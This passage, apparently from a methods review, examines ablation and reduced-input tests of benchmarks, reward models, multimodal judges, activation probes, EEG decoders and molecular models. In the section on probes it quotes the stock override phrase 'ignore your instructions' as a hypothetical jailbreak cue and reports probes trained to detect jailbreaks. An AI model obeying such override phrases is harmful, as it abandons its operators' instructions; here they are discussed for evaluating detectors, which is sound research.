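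Relying on word counts is hardest to justify when the task is to identify who did what to whom. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, gives the pair "the dog saw the cat" and "the cat saw the dog", but concludes that many examples do not require word order. A benchmark with questions about these roles may not test them if only one arrangement of the words is plausible. Testing them requires sentences such as "the nurse thanked the doctor", where the reverse is also plausible.

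Models appear able to represent who did what to whom in a sentence. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) examined the internal representations of four language models. Some attention heads tracked these roles reliably, but the roles influenced the models' overall representations of sentences less than they influence people's. A model that ignores word order on a benchmark may do so only because the benchmark doesn't require it.

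### Word frequencies in the training data

The vocabulary of a benchmark can affect scores in another way, through its resemblance to the text a model was trained on. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measure that resemblance with a cross-entropy between two lists of word frequencies:

UCE(Q, P) = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

Q(w) is the share of the benchmark's words that are w, and P(w) is the same share in the training data. Cross-entropy is low when words common in the benchmark are also common in the training data. Suppose a science term makes up 1% of a benchmark's words, 1 in 1,000 words of one training collection, and 1 in 4,000 of another. That term alone makes the second collection's cross-entropy higher by 0.01 × log₂ 4, or 0.02 bits.

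Kim and colleagues trained models of three sizes from scratch on four collections of web text and scored them on ten benchmarks. The collections whose word frequencies best matched a benchmark generally produced the highest scores on it. A collection's overall reputation for quality predicted scores less reliably. C4, an older collection, produced higher scores than two newer and better-regarded ones on HellaSwag and PIQA, and its word frequencies were also the closest match to those benchmarks.

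These collections differ in many ways besides vocabulary, so Kim and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They ranked the documents in one collection by how much each improved the match with seven target benchmarks, kept the best 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, and trained a new model on the same amount of text from each subset. The average score on the target benchmarks rose by about 14 points for each bit of improvement in the match. Scores on four other benchmarks showed no such trend.

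The experiment shows that choosing training text by its word frequencies can raise a particular benchmark score without improving the model in general. It does not show that the models answer by counting words, because documents with the right vocabulary also tend to contain relevant facts and a similar style, and a model could learn from all of these. The models had at most 3.4 billion parameters and chose the answer to which they assigned the highest probability as a continuation. The effect may differ in a large model that reasons before it answers.

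### Shortening a long text

Tests of context length keep the words in order but remove some of the surrounding text. The simplest version cuts every document after a fixed number of tokens. If the score doesn't drop, the benchmark may not test the use of long texts, or the cut may have removed too little.

SHELF illustrates the second possibility. Bommarito ran the same model with limits of 2,048 and 8,192 tokens, and it scored 0.865 and 0.866 on subjects. But the median document has 326 words, so the whole text usually fits within both limits. Even if one document in ten lost its ending and accuracy on those documents fell by 20 points, the overall score would drop by only 2 points. Experimenters should therefore report results separately for the documents that were shortened. It also helps to know where in the text the answer is, since a document's subject is often clear from its first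 paragraph, while a question about a contract may depend on one clause near the end.

Testing current models on truncated documents also requires a comparison with no document. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5 answered half of the questions in HotpotQA without any of the accompanying text. If a model scores 55% with a tenth of a document and 50% with no document, the tenth has contributed very little.

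### Questions that should need two facts

HotpotQA was meant to require multi-hop reasoning, in which a model combines facts from different places. In its standard form, each question comes with ten paragraphs, two of which contain the necessary facts. Consider an invented example:

- Question: In which city was the architect of Harrow Library born?
- First paragraph: Lena Voss designed Harrow Library.
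- Second paragraph: Lena Voss is an architect who was born in Graz.

The intended solution is to identify Voss as the library's architect and then find that Voss was born in Graz. But if no other paragraph gives an architect's birthplace, a model can find "Graz" in the second paragraph without identifying who designed the library.

A single-hop test measures how often a model can answer multi-hop questions from a single paragraph. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019), Min, Wallace and colleagues trained a BERT model that read each paragraph separately, so it could not combine information across them. It scored an F1 of 67, comparable to the best multi-hop systems at the time. People who did not see all the necessary paragraphs could still answer more than 80% of the questions, so the weakness lay largely in the questions and the choice of distracting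 paragraphs.

Chen and Durrett tightened the restriction in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019). Their models scored each sentence separately but still solved a large share of the items in HotpotQA and a similar benchmark, WikiHop. In one version of WikiHop, a model could do well from the questions and candidate answers alone. Both tests retrained models on the reduced input, so they don't show whether the multi-hop systems worked the same way.

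In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (2020), Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues proposed a more general test for what they call disconnected reasoning, in which a model reaches an answer without connecting the supporting facts. In the example, the test would present the question once without the first paragraph and once without the second, leaving the distracting paragraphs in place. If the model can produce "Graz" from these separate readings, it did not need to see the two facts together. Unlike a single-paragraph model, the test works with any system, and it can also check whether a system finds each supporting fact separately.

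XLNet, a large model of the time, had an F1 of 72 on HotpotQA, but "Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?" attributes only 18 of those points to reasoning that combined facts. XLNet could score the other 54 without connecting the facts, though it may still have connected them in some of those items. A much simpler network gained about as much from combining facts, so most of the apparent progress had come from getting better at answering without connecting them.

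A current model may already know where an architect was born, so memory, as well as poorly chosen distractors, can explain a correct answer when one paragraph is missing. Removing both supporting paragraphs, or inventing the names as in the example, would help distinguish these two explanations.

### Naming the faulty file

SWE-bench is a programming benchmark in which models repair code using real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. Normally a model has to search the project to find the fault. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam gave models only the bug report and asked for the path of the file that needed changing. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of 500 problems, the best model named the correct file 76% of the time.

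One explanation is that the models memorized the projects and their bug fixes, which were public long before the models were trained. But a bug report can also contain strong clues, such as an error message that names the file or a module name that translates directly into a path. A model could use such clues in a project it had never seen.

To separate the two, Liang and colleagues gave models the same task on projects outside SWE-bench, where the best result was 53%. If reports from both sets of projects are equally informative, clues in the reports and common naming habits could account for much of the 76%. The remaining 23 points seem to come from memory, but this estimate is rough because SWE-bench's projects are unusually well known and the models may also have seen some of the outside projects in training.

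It also matters whether a model remembers a project's layout or the fix for a particular bug. Suppose a user reports that Django, a popular web framework, prints dates incorrectly. A programmer who knows Django well would look in "django/utils/dateformat.py" without having seen that report before. A model that remembers the layout has similar knowledge, which is useful for working on Django. But if it remembers the actual fix, its score is weak evidence of how it would handle a new bug.

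A second experiment in the paper suggests that the models had memorised text. When they had to reproduce functions from the projects, up to 35% of five-token sequences matched the original on SWE-bench, compared with at most 18% on other coding benchmarks. Clues in a bug report can't easily explain that difference, but a model could have memorised a famous project's code without memorising any particular repair. Testing models on new bug reports from the same 12 projects, filed after their training ended, would better distinguish these possibilities. If accuracy stayed near 76%, knowledge of the projects would be enough to explain it, but if it fell towards 53%, the models had probably remembered the old reports or their fixes.

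## Ablation tests on reward models, activation probes and scientific data

Researchers also run ablation tests on models used for measurement or scientific prediction. If a classifier is supposed to detect toxicity from a language model's internal state, or a network is supposed to read words from brain signals, they remove the internal state or the brain signals.

### Reward models

A reward model scores the answers that other models write. Developers use these scores to train language models and to pick the best of several candidate answers. For a mathematics problem, the score should estimate how likely a solution is to be correct given the problem, so it should depend on how the two relate. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave the reward model the solution without the problem.

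In one experiment, a small Llama 3.2 model generated eight solutions to each problem, and a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B picked the one with the highest score. An outcome reward model scores a solution as a whole, while a process reward model scores each step. The table shows how often the chosen solution was right, averaged over four benchmarks.

| What the reward model received | Outcome model | Process model |
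|---|---|---|
| Problem and solution | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| Solution only | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| Problem and second half of solution | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| Problem and first half of solution | 32.6% | 29.7% |
| Solution with a different problem | 24.0% | 23.2% |
| No reward model, one solution per problem | 24.8% | 24.8% |

Without the problem, the outcome model kept 7.4 of the 10.4 points (71%) that it had added to the accuracy of a single solution, and the process model kept 77% of its gain. Xu and colleagues conclude that the problem matters less than the reasoning steps, but for the outcome model, removing the problem lowered accuracy as much as removing half of the solution. They also stress that a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model lost only 0.4 points without the problem when it chose among 16 solutions by a stronger mathematics model. With the problem, however, the reward model had added only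 2.1 points.

Solutions often repeat the facts of the problem. Suppose Ana has 12 pens and gives away 5. A solution that reads "Ana starts with 12 pens and gives away 5, so she has 12 − 5 = 8 left" contains an arithmetic error, and a reward model can reject it without seeing the problem. The model needs the problem to reject a solution that starts from 15 pens and subtracts correctly. If most wrong solutions contain internal mistakes, a reward model will score quite well without seeing the problems.

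When the problems were mismatched, the reward models' choices became slightly worse than a single solution, which shows that the models do use the problem when they have it. A model that looked only at the solution would have made the same choices and kept its advantage. Xu and colleagues also replaced the numbers in the problems with random ones, which changed the scores more than removing the problem did. They describe this as sensitivity to consistency rather than to causal correctness. But a solution to the old problem is usually wrong for the new one, so a good reward model should change its score too.

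The experiments therefore support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. Solutions contain much of the information needed to rank them, and the reward models also check them against the problem. The experiments don't show how well a model would distinguish a correct solution from a flawless solution to a slightly different problem.

Reward models trained on human preferences can rely on cues simpler than the quality of an answer. *RRM* (2024) points out that if 80% of the preferred answers in a dataset are longer than the rejected ones, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens. Removing the question would leave that cue intact. An experimenter would have to compare answers of equal length to find out whether a model relies on it.

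### Multimodal judges

A multimodal judge decides whether an answer to a question about an image is correct. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested judges on medical images, charts and pictures that tend to provoke false descriptions. The intended signal was the image, which they replaced with a blank in one experiment.

Rejection rates alone would be a poor measure of the effect. A judge that rejected everything when it saw a blank would catch every wrong answer. Cai and colleagues therefore used a measure from signal detection theory:

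d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of correct answers rejected)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A judge that rejects correct and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of 0. When given the images, 14 judges rejected an average of 42.4% of wrong answers and 23.3% of correct ones. These rates give a d′ of −0.19 + 0.73 = 0.54, which is weak discrimination.

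The blank image lowered d′ in 40 of 44 cases (11 judges under four conditions). The judges' decisions therefore depended on the images, as the designers intended. The cases are not independent, since the same judges and questions recur, and the count doesn't show how large the declines were.

Judges that use the image can still be misled by text. When Cai and colleagues added an ordinary explanation in support of each answer, the judges rejected only 29.7% of wrong answers and 12.6% of correct ones. These rates give a d′ of about 0.61, so the explanations made the judges more willing to accept any answer, but not clearly better or worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. On one set of easy questions, 93.2% of which the judges could answer correctly themselves, persuasive explanations lowered their rejection of deliberately wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

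### Probes and their text-only rivals

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes a text. Researchers train probes to detect properties such as toxicity, hoping to learn what the model represents. The activations are the intended signal, so the ablation test removes them and measures how well a text-only baseline predicts the same labels.

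In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B and transferred them to other models. They had no labels for the new models' activations, so they matched the models' responses to the same unlabelled texts. For comparison, they trained a TF-IDF classifier on single words and word pairs. Scores are AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so chance is 0.5.

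| Concept | TF-IDF | Probe on original model | Transferred to Qwen 3B | Transferred to Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.903 | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.926 |
| Jailbreaking (attempts to bypass safety rules) | 0.981 | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.669 |
| Sentiment | 0.834 | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.972 |
| Content that moderators should flag | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.836 | 0.820 |

The probes' advantage over word counts (TF-IDF) depends on the concept. Word counts match the original probe on jailbreaking and nearly match it on moderation, but fall 14 points short on sentiment, where negation and sarcasm matter. Comparing word counts with only the transferred probes would make activations look less useful than they are, because the transfer itself loses information. For example, the jailbreaking probe lost 30 points when transferred to Mistral.

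To make vocabulary less helpful, Lee and Kondor then removed every test example that contained any of the 50 words most useful to TF-IDF. They also built a balanced test set in which positive and negative examples had similar vocabulary.

| Concept | Classifier | Ordinary test | Without key words | Similar vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | TF-IDF | 0.904 | 0.751 | 0.706 |
| | Probe | 0.951 | 0.969 | 0.852 |
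| Sentiment | TF-IDF | 0.845 | 0.702 | 0.831 |
| | Probe | 0.966 | 0.944 | 0.969 |
| Jailbreaking | TF-IDF | 0.982 | – | 0.828 |
| | Probe | 0.934 | – | 0.778 |
| Moderation | TF-IDF | 0.867 | 0.784 | 0.725 |
| | Probe | 0.836 | 0.907 | 0.767 |

The probes in this table are the ones transferred to Qwen 3B. On toxicity, the probe held up much better than TF-IDF, so it can't be relying only on the 50 key words. But the first test is biased against TF-IDF, because Lee and Kondor chose the words that were most useful to it. The moderation result is also uncertain, since the probe's 95% interval runs from 0.72 to 1.0. The test was impossible for jailbreaking because every jailbreak in the test set contained at least one of the 50 words.

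### What a matching score leaves open

When a TF-IDF classifier matches a probe's score, vocabulary is enough to predict the labels in that benchmark, but the probe itself may not use vocabulary. The TF-IDF classifier is a different model with a different input, so its score, like the result of a retrained ablation test, is evidence about the data rather than about the probe.

Suppose every jailbreak in a benchmark contains the phrase "ignore your instructions", and no harmless prompt does. A TF-IDF classifier could detect the phrase, while a probe could detect the model's internal representation of an attempt to break its rules. Both would get a perfect score. Their outputs would differ on a news article that quotes the phrase and on a jailbreak with new wording, but the benchmark contains neither. To find out what the probe detects, an experimenter has to add such items or examine the probe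 itself.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces probes' scores back to features inside the model. A small set of early-layer features that respond to particular words largely explained how confident its toxicity probe was. No such set explained its sentiment probe. That probe's most heavily weighted feature was active in 87 of 100 prompts, almost equally for positive and negative reviews, so it seems to mark a text as a film review without indicating the verdict. This pattern fits Lee and Kondor's finding that word counts do better on toxicity than on sentiment, although they tested different probes.

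Beating TF-IDF is also limited evidence, because a model computes its activations from the text, and a stronger text classifier might match any probe that detects a property of the text. The sentiment probe clearly uses more than word counts, but a good reader might be able to get everything it uses from the review.

Whether this matters depends on why someone built the probe. A developer who wants a cheap toxicity filter should prefer the text-only baseline if it works equally well on realistic data. A researcher who wants to know whether the model represents toxicity has no reason to discard the probe just because toxic texts also have a distinctive vocabulary. If the claim is that activations reveal something about the model beyond its input, the fair baseline is a reader that understands the text but has no access to the activations.

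### Descriptions of activations

Some tools use a second language model, the verbalizer, to describe a target model's activations or answer questions about them. These tools are meant to convey privileged information, which is information about the target model that its input alone doesn't reveal. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual benchmark for these tools requires such information.

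Each item in the benchmark has a subject, a relation and an object, such as the United States, currency and dollar. The target model processes a text that mentions the subject, and the verbalizer has to name the object. The researchers tested two tools. Patchscopes inserts the activation for one token into the verbalizer without extra training, and LIT (Latent Interpretation Tuning) trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations from a whole text. For the baseline, they gave an ordinary copy of the model the original text and the question, without the activations.

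With Llama 3.1 8B as both target and verbalizer, LIT and the baseline each averaged 64%, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral 8B, the baseline scored 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. Success on this benchmark therefore isn't evidence that a tool has extracted the target model's knowledge.

Unlike the verbalizers, the baseline had the input text. Li and colleagues therefore trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama model, which also averaged 64%. So the activations hold enough of the original for a verbalizer to infer what the text was about and answer from information in its own weights, though this doesn't prove that LIT works that way.

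A second experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers trained target models, but not the verbalizers, on biographies of invented people. In one version, a person's attributes fitted stereotypes about their name, and LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people before training the target, LIT's country accuracy fell to 3%. The verbalizer's answers for these people matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones that the target had learned. In a third version, with made-up names and attributes, both tools scored zero on all six attributes, although the target model had learned the facts.

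LIT's 72% therefore came largely from guessing a country from a name. The scores of zero show that the tools failed to extract information the target model had, but the activations may still have contained it.

Li and colleagues also tried the reverse, with a verbalizer that had learned about the invented people and a target that had not. A faithful tool should not have been able to give the people's attributes, but the two tools got between 12% and 50% right. Some of these correct answers may have been luck, because each attribute had at most ten possible values in this version and Patchscopes was scored as correct if any of its many outputs contained the answer.

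### Noise in place of brain signals

EEG records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. EEG-to-text models try to use this recording to reconstruct the sentence a person is reading or imagining, which could one day help people who can't speak. In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) replaced the recording with random numbers to test whether the models depend on it.

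They trained each model once on EEG and once on noise, then tested both versions on both inputs. Their main model used BART, a pretrained language model, to generate the text. They measured BLEU-1, which is roughly the percentage of words in the output that also appear in the correct sentence. Earlier researchers had scored such models with teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct previous words at every step.

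| Trained on | Tested on | With teacher forcing | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.31 | 13.69 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.34 | 13.87 |
| Noise | EEG | 39.67 | 14.05 |
| Noise | Noise | 39.69 | 14.22 |

This design combines a frozen test with a retrained one. The second row shows that the finished model didn't use the EEG. The last row shows that a model of the same kind could do equally well without ever receiving EEG. Unfamiliar input can't explain the results, because performance didn't drop.

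Teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct beginning of the sentence, hid the problem by tripling the scores, because a language model can often guess the next word from the words before it. Without that help, the models tended to begin with "He was", whatever the person had read. Without teacher forcing, a version built on another language model, T5, scored about one point higher on EEG than on noise. But the version trained on noise also gained 0.4 points when tested on EEG, which it had never been trained on, so differences of this size are weak evidence that a model can decode EEG.

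Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, repeated the comparison with eight models on the same dataset, ZuCo, and again found no advantage for real EEG. They suspected the recordings were the problem, since brain signals drift over time and ZuCo doesn't repeat sentences across sessions. For a new dataset, COFETT, participants imagined each sentence several times over several days. The models had to produce a numerical representation of the sentence's meaning instead of its words. The correlation with the correct representation was 0.09 to 0.17 for EEG and 0.01 to 0.07 for noise.

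The exact gap is uncertain, because the paper reports identical noise scores for ZuCo and COFETT for all eight models. A higher score on real recordings than on noise also doesn't prove that a model has decoded language. Participants imagined one set of texts on days 1 to 4 and another on days 5 to 8, so a model that detected only the drift in the recordings between those periods could identify which set a sentence belonged to. Swapping recordings between sentences from the same session would be a stricter control than noise, because it would keep the drift and remove only the link between recording and sentence.

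A collapse in performance on noise can also be hard to interpret. *Escaping the BLEU Trap* (2026) reports that one baseline performed identically on EEG and noise, while its own method produced gibberish from noise and recalled almost no content words. The test replaced the EEG with noise only after training, so the collapse shows that the trained model responds to its input, but the model could have done worse partly because the noise was unlike its training data. *Assembling the Mind's Mosaic* (2026) instead compares its EEG decoder with three baselines that ignore the EEG. They guess units of meaning at random, according to their frequency, or by always choosing the most common one. All three did poorly, so the frequency of these units alone does not explain the decoder's results.

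Similar controls apply when researchers predict brain activity from language models. Jia (2026), in *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, used features from eight language models to predict brain recordings of people following films and podcasts. The features often predicted brain activity better than simple properties of the stimulus. The controls included random features with the same number of dimensions, features shifted in time, and features from text with shuffled words. In two datasets, only 67 of 432 combinations of model, layer and measure passed the test against such controls. The test was strict because Jia compared each combination with the best-performing control, and one of several controls may do well by luck. Still, most of the predictive success in those datasets doesn't show that the brain and the model process language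 alike.

### Covering the diagnostic region

In a medical image, the intended signal usually lies in one region, such as the mole in a photograph of skin. If a network can learn to diagnose from pictures with that region covered, it is probably using a cue elsewhere, like the hospital tokens in the blacked-out X-rays. A breathing tube is another such cue, since it indicates serious illness only because doctors have already recognised the illness.

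The cover itself can add a new cue. Blacking out each mole along its outline leaves a patch with the mole's exact size and shape, two of the things doctors look at. Covering the same large rectangle in every picture avoids this. The experimenter can also cover everything except the diagnostic region to find out how much a network can learn from that region alone.

### Half of a molecular complex

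Many drugs are small molecules, called ligands, that work by binding to a protein. Binding affinity is the strength of that binding. Models that predict affinity usually receive the three-dimensional structure of the protein and ligand together, and they are meant to base their predictions on how well the two fit.

Yang, Shen and Huang (2020), in *Predicting or Pretending*, trained a network on PDBbind, a collection of protein-ligand structures with measured affinities, and retrained it on only the proteins or only the ligands. In the higher-quality part of the collection, the network trained on proteins alone did as well as the one trained on complete structures. The squared correlation between predicted and measured affinities was 0.84 for proteins alone, 0.80 for complete structures and 0.71 for ligands alone.

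The random split between training and test data made this possible. PDBbind contains many similar proteins and many similar ligands, so a network could match a test protein to a similar one in the training data and predict a similar affinity. When Yang and colleagues kept similar proteins on one side of the split, the protein-only score fell from 0.84 to 0.63. Doing the same with similar ligands lowered the ligand-only score from 0.71 to 0.48.

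They also tested the network trained on complete structures on a task it could not solve from either half alone, ranking proteins by how strongly a given ligand binds them. The ligand is the same throughout, so knowing which ligands tend to bind strongly does not help. On an index where 1 is perfect and 0 is random, the network scored 0.01.

Benchmarks for predicting whether a molecule binds at all can have a different flaw. DUD-E mixes known binders with decoys. Its designers chose decoys that match the binders in six properties, such as weight, but differ in structure, presumably to make them unlikely to bind. This made structure a cue. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which one type of network scored an AUROC of 0.84 from the ligand's structure alone, while another study had reported 0.86 for the same general type of network with the protein included.

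Researchers usually train binding affinity models on PDBbind and test them on a separate benchmark called CASF. Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, found that 49% of the CASF complexes had a very similar counterpart in PDBbind. A lookup that averaged the affinities of the five training ligands most similar to the test ligand reached a correlation of 0.707 on the 2016 version of CASF. Including the protein in the search raised this only to 0.716.

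They then built a filtered training set, PDBbind CleanSplit, without the close matches. The ligand lookup's score fell to 0.625. When they retrained Pafnucy, a well-known 2018 model, on the new set, its score fell nearly to the level of the lookups, while a newer model, GenScore, lost much less. *HonestAffinity* (2026) reports similar losses on another filtered version of PDBbind, with correlations for several published models dropping by 0.10 to 0.20. The ligand lookup still predicts fairly well on CleanSplit. This may be partly due to leftover similarity and partly to real chemistry, since certain kinds of molecule bind strongly to many proteins.

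Graber and colleagues also trained their own model, GEMS, on CleanSplit. It kept a high score on CASF but failed to make accurate predictions when they omitted the protein. They interpret this as evidence that GEMS genuinely understands protein–ligand interactions, but the ablation can't show that. A model could give each protein one number for how strongly it tends to bind, give each ligand another, and add the two. Removing the protein would ruin its predictions, even though they never reflected how well a particular ligand fits a particular protein. The drug-ranking task would expose part of this failure, because such a model would rank the proteins in the same order for every drug.

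## When a reduced-input model succeeds

A high hypothesis-only or blind score often leads researchers to dismiss the scores of ordinary models on the same benchmark. Their argument usually runs as follows:

1. The reduced input lacks the intended signal.
2. A model that receives only the reduced input beats the chance level.
3. So a model can answer at least some of the items without the intended signal.
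4. A model that receives the full input answers them in the same way.
5. So the full-input model's score does not measure the task.

The first two steps are factual claims, and either can be wrong. For example, models sometimes infer a missing exam question from its answer options, so removing a text doesn't always remove its information. A small margin over chance can also be luck. But if both claims are true, the third step follows, because the reduced-input model has answered the items without the signal.

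The fourth step does not follow. A retrained model had to learn the cues because it had nothing else to learn from, but a finished model may use them only when it cannot use the intended method. Similarly, a student who can guess half the answers on an exam from the options alone may still read the questions when they are available.

A critic of the benchmark may not need the fourth step. Simple classifiers labelled two-thirds of SNLI correctly from the hypotheses alone, so a score of 67% is not evidence of inference, however the model got it. The fourth step matters when the claim is about what a particular model does. Even then, the fifth step is too strong if the model uses cues on some items and compares the texts on others.

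### Editing the premise

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) provide the main evidence against assuming the fourth step in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They trained one RoBERTa model on SNLI's hypotheses alone, which scored 70%, and another on both premises and hypotheses, which scored 91%. They then selected items likely to contain cues from those that either the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based classifier had labelled correctly. In each of 300 such items, they kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that a different label became correct.

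In one example, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she is walking the ox through a green field, so the hypothesis is false. The premise is then edited so that the ox is carrying her across the Sahara, which makes the hypothesis true. Any cue in the hypothesis still favors "contradiction", so a model that doesn't use the premise will give the same answer as before.

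The full-input model labelled about 73% of the edited items correctly, so it can't have been ignoring the premises. It couldn't have succeeded by matching a few words either, because the word-based classifier, which also read both texts, scored 16%. On another 300 items, from a related task with two possible answers, the full-input model scored about 75%.

Accuracy on SNLI was between 76% and 90% for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. Workers often made a hypothesis neutral by adding a detail. That detail remains after the edit, so the model may still have been using it as a sign of "neutral".

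The title's "they don't" is therefore too strong. The model was also 18 points less accurate on the edited items than on the ordinary test. Reliance on cues could explain some of that drop, and harder or more debatable items could explain the rest. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that the model overcame the cues in many cases but not all. They call partial-input scores "agnostic warning signs" because the scores show that a full-input model might be ignoring the context but don't establish that it is.

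### Counting shared answers

A full-input model and a reduced-input model can get many of the same items right without using the same shortcut. Suppose the full-input model gets 90 of 100 items right and the reduced-input model, which doesn't see the premise, gets 60. The full-input model makes only 10 errors, so it must get at least 50 of those 60 right. If the two models' successes were unrelated, it would be expected to get 90% of them right, or 54. A report that it solved 54 of the 60 would therefore not be evidence of a common shortcut, because it would only restate the model's overall accuracy.

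Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, give a way to correct for this. Two models agree on an item, in their sense, if both get it right or both get it wrong. For models with accuracies p₁ and p₂ whose errors are independent, the expected agreement is

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

and the corrected measure, which they call error consistency, is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

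where c_obs is the observed agreement. In the example, c_exp is 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58.

| Both right | Both wrong | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (the minimum) | 0 | 50% | −0.19 |
| 54 | 4 | 58% | 0 |
| 60 (the maximum) | 10 | 70% | 0.29 |

The correction matters even more for accurate models. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out that two independent observers who are each right 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of items. For small samples, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) provides a significance test that simulates independent observers with the same accuracies.

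A significant result still wouldn't establish the fourth step. If the full-input model got all 60 of the shared items right, luck would be a poor explanation, since independent models would do this only about once in 20,000 tries. But some items are easy by any method. A short, clear hypothesis may help both a model that compares the texts and one that looks for cues. A low κ doesn't prove that the models use different methods either, because κ can't exceed 0.29 with these two accuracies. Geirhos and colleagues describe two sorting programs that work differently but always produce the same list, so comparing their outputs couldn't distinguish them.

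### Items on which the cue misleads

Better evidence comes from items where the cue and the intended signal lead to different answers. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a large set of these called HANS. It targets three faulty rules that a model might learn for deciding that a premise entails a hypothesis:

- All the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. This fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
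- The hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- The hypothesis is a complete clause or phrase of the premise. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

These rules work well on ordinary data. In MultiNLI's training set, the word rule gives the right label for 2,158 of the items it applies to and the wrong one for 261. HANS has 30,000 items made from templates, and each rule gives the right label for half of its items.

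McCoy and colleagues trained four models, including BERT, on MultiNLI. All four labelled nearly every HANS item correctly when the rule gave the right answer, but mostly fewer than 10% when it gave the wrong one. A model that guessed because the sentences were too difficult should have scored about 50% in both cases. Scores near zero require a consistent preference for "entailment". Online workers found HANS harder than MultiNLI, but their accuracy was similar whether the rule was right (75%) or wrong (77%).

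The sentences in HANS are artificial, and Joshi and colleagues' warning about rare constructions applies to them. Every hypothesis repeats words from its premise, so HANS alone can't show whether a model follows a rule about repeated words or tends to label odd sentences as entailed. The three rules all compare the two texts, so a hypothesis-only model could not have used them. The failures on HANS therefore support the conclusion that a MultiNLI score doesn't measure inference, but not the claim that full-input models answer as hypothesis-only models do, because the full-input models used a different shortcut.

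HANS also shows that models can agree closely on one benchmark and still differ widely on another. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the examples and the starting values of the final classifier. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI, and any two gave the same label to 93.1% of the items on average. On HANS items that swap the subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. A result from one training run may therefore be a poor predictor of the next. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work which found that the models that failed on such items and those that did better had settled in separate regions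 of parameter space.

A contrast set tests the same thing with less artificial items. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits to existing test items from ten datasets, usually changing the correct answer. A model solved a set only if it got the original and every edited version right.

| Dataset | Original items | Edited items | Whole sets solved |
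|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reasoning about numbers in a passage) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0% |
| NLVR2 (statements about two images) | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1% |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8% |
| PERSPECTRUM (is an opinion for or against a claim?) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8% |

For four of the datasets, the researchers also tested members of their own team who hadn't written the edits. These people scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited items than on the originals, so added difficulty probably explains only part of the models' losses.

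A model that fails on a contrast set does not apply the right rule near those items, but the failure doesn't identify the cue. Passing doesn't show that the model applies the right rule, because no set covers every possible change, and Gardner and colleagues therefore write that contrast sets have "solely negative predictive power". An edit can also change the cue along with the answer. In one film review, Gardner and colleagues changed "promising" to "perfect" and "fails miserably" to a phrase about a deep connection with the audience, and a model that counts positive words would get both versions right. Srikanth and Rudinger avoided this problem by leaving the text that contained the cue unchanged.

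### Swapping in another premise

Editing items by hand is slow, and deleting the premise gives a trained model unfamiliar input. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) instead replaces the premise with one from another item. The input is still a normal pair of texts, but the two are almost always unrelated, so the correct label becomes "neutral". The paper's attentiveness score is the share of the model's "entailment" and "contradiction" answers that change after the swap.

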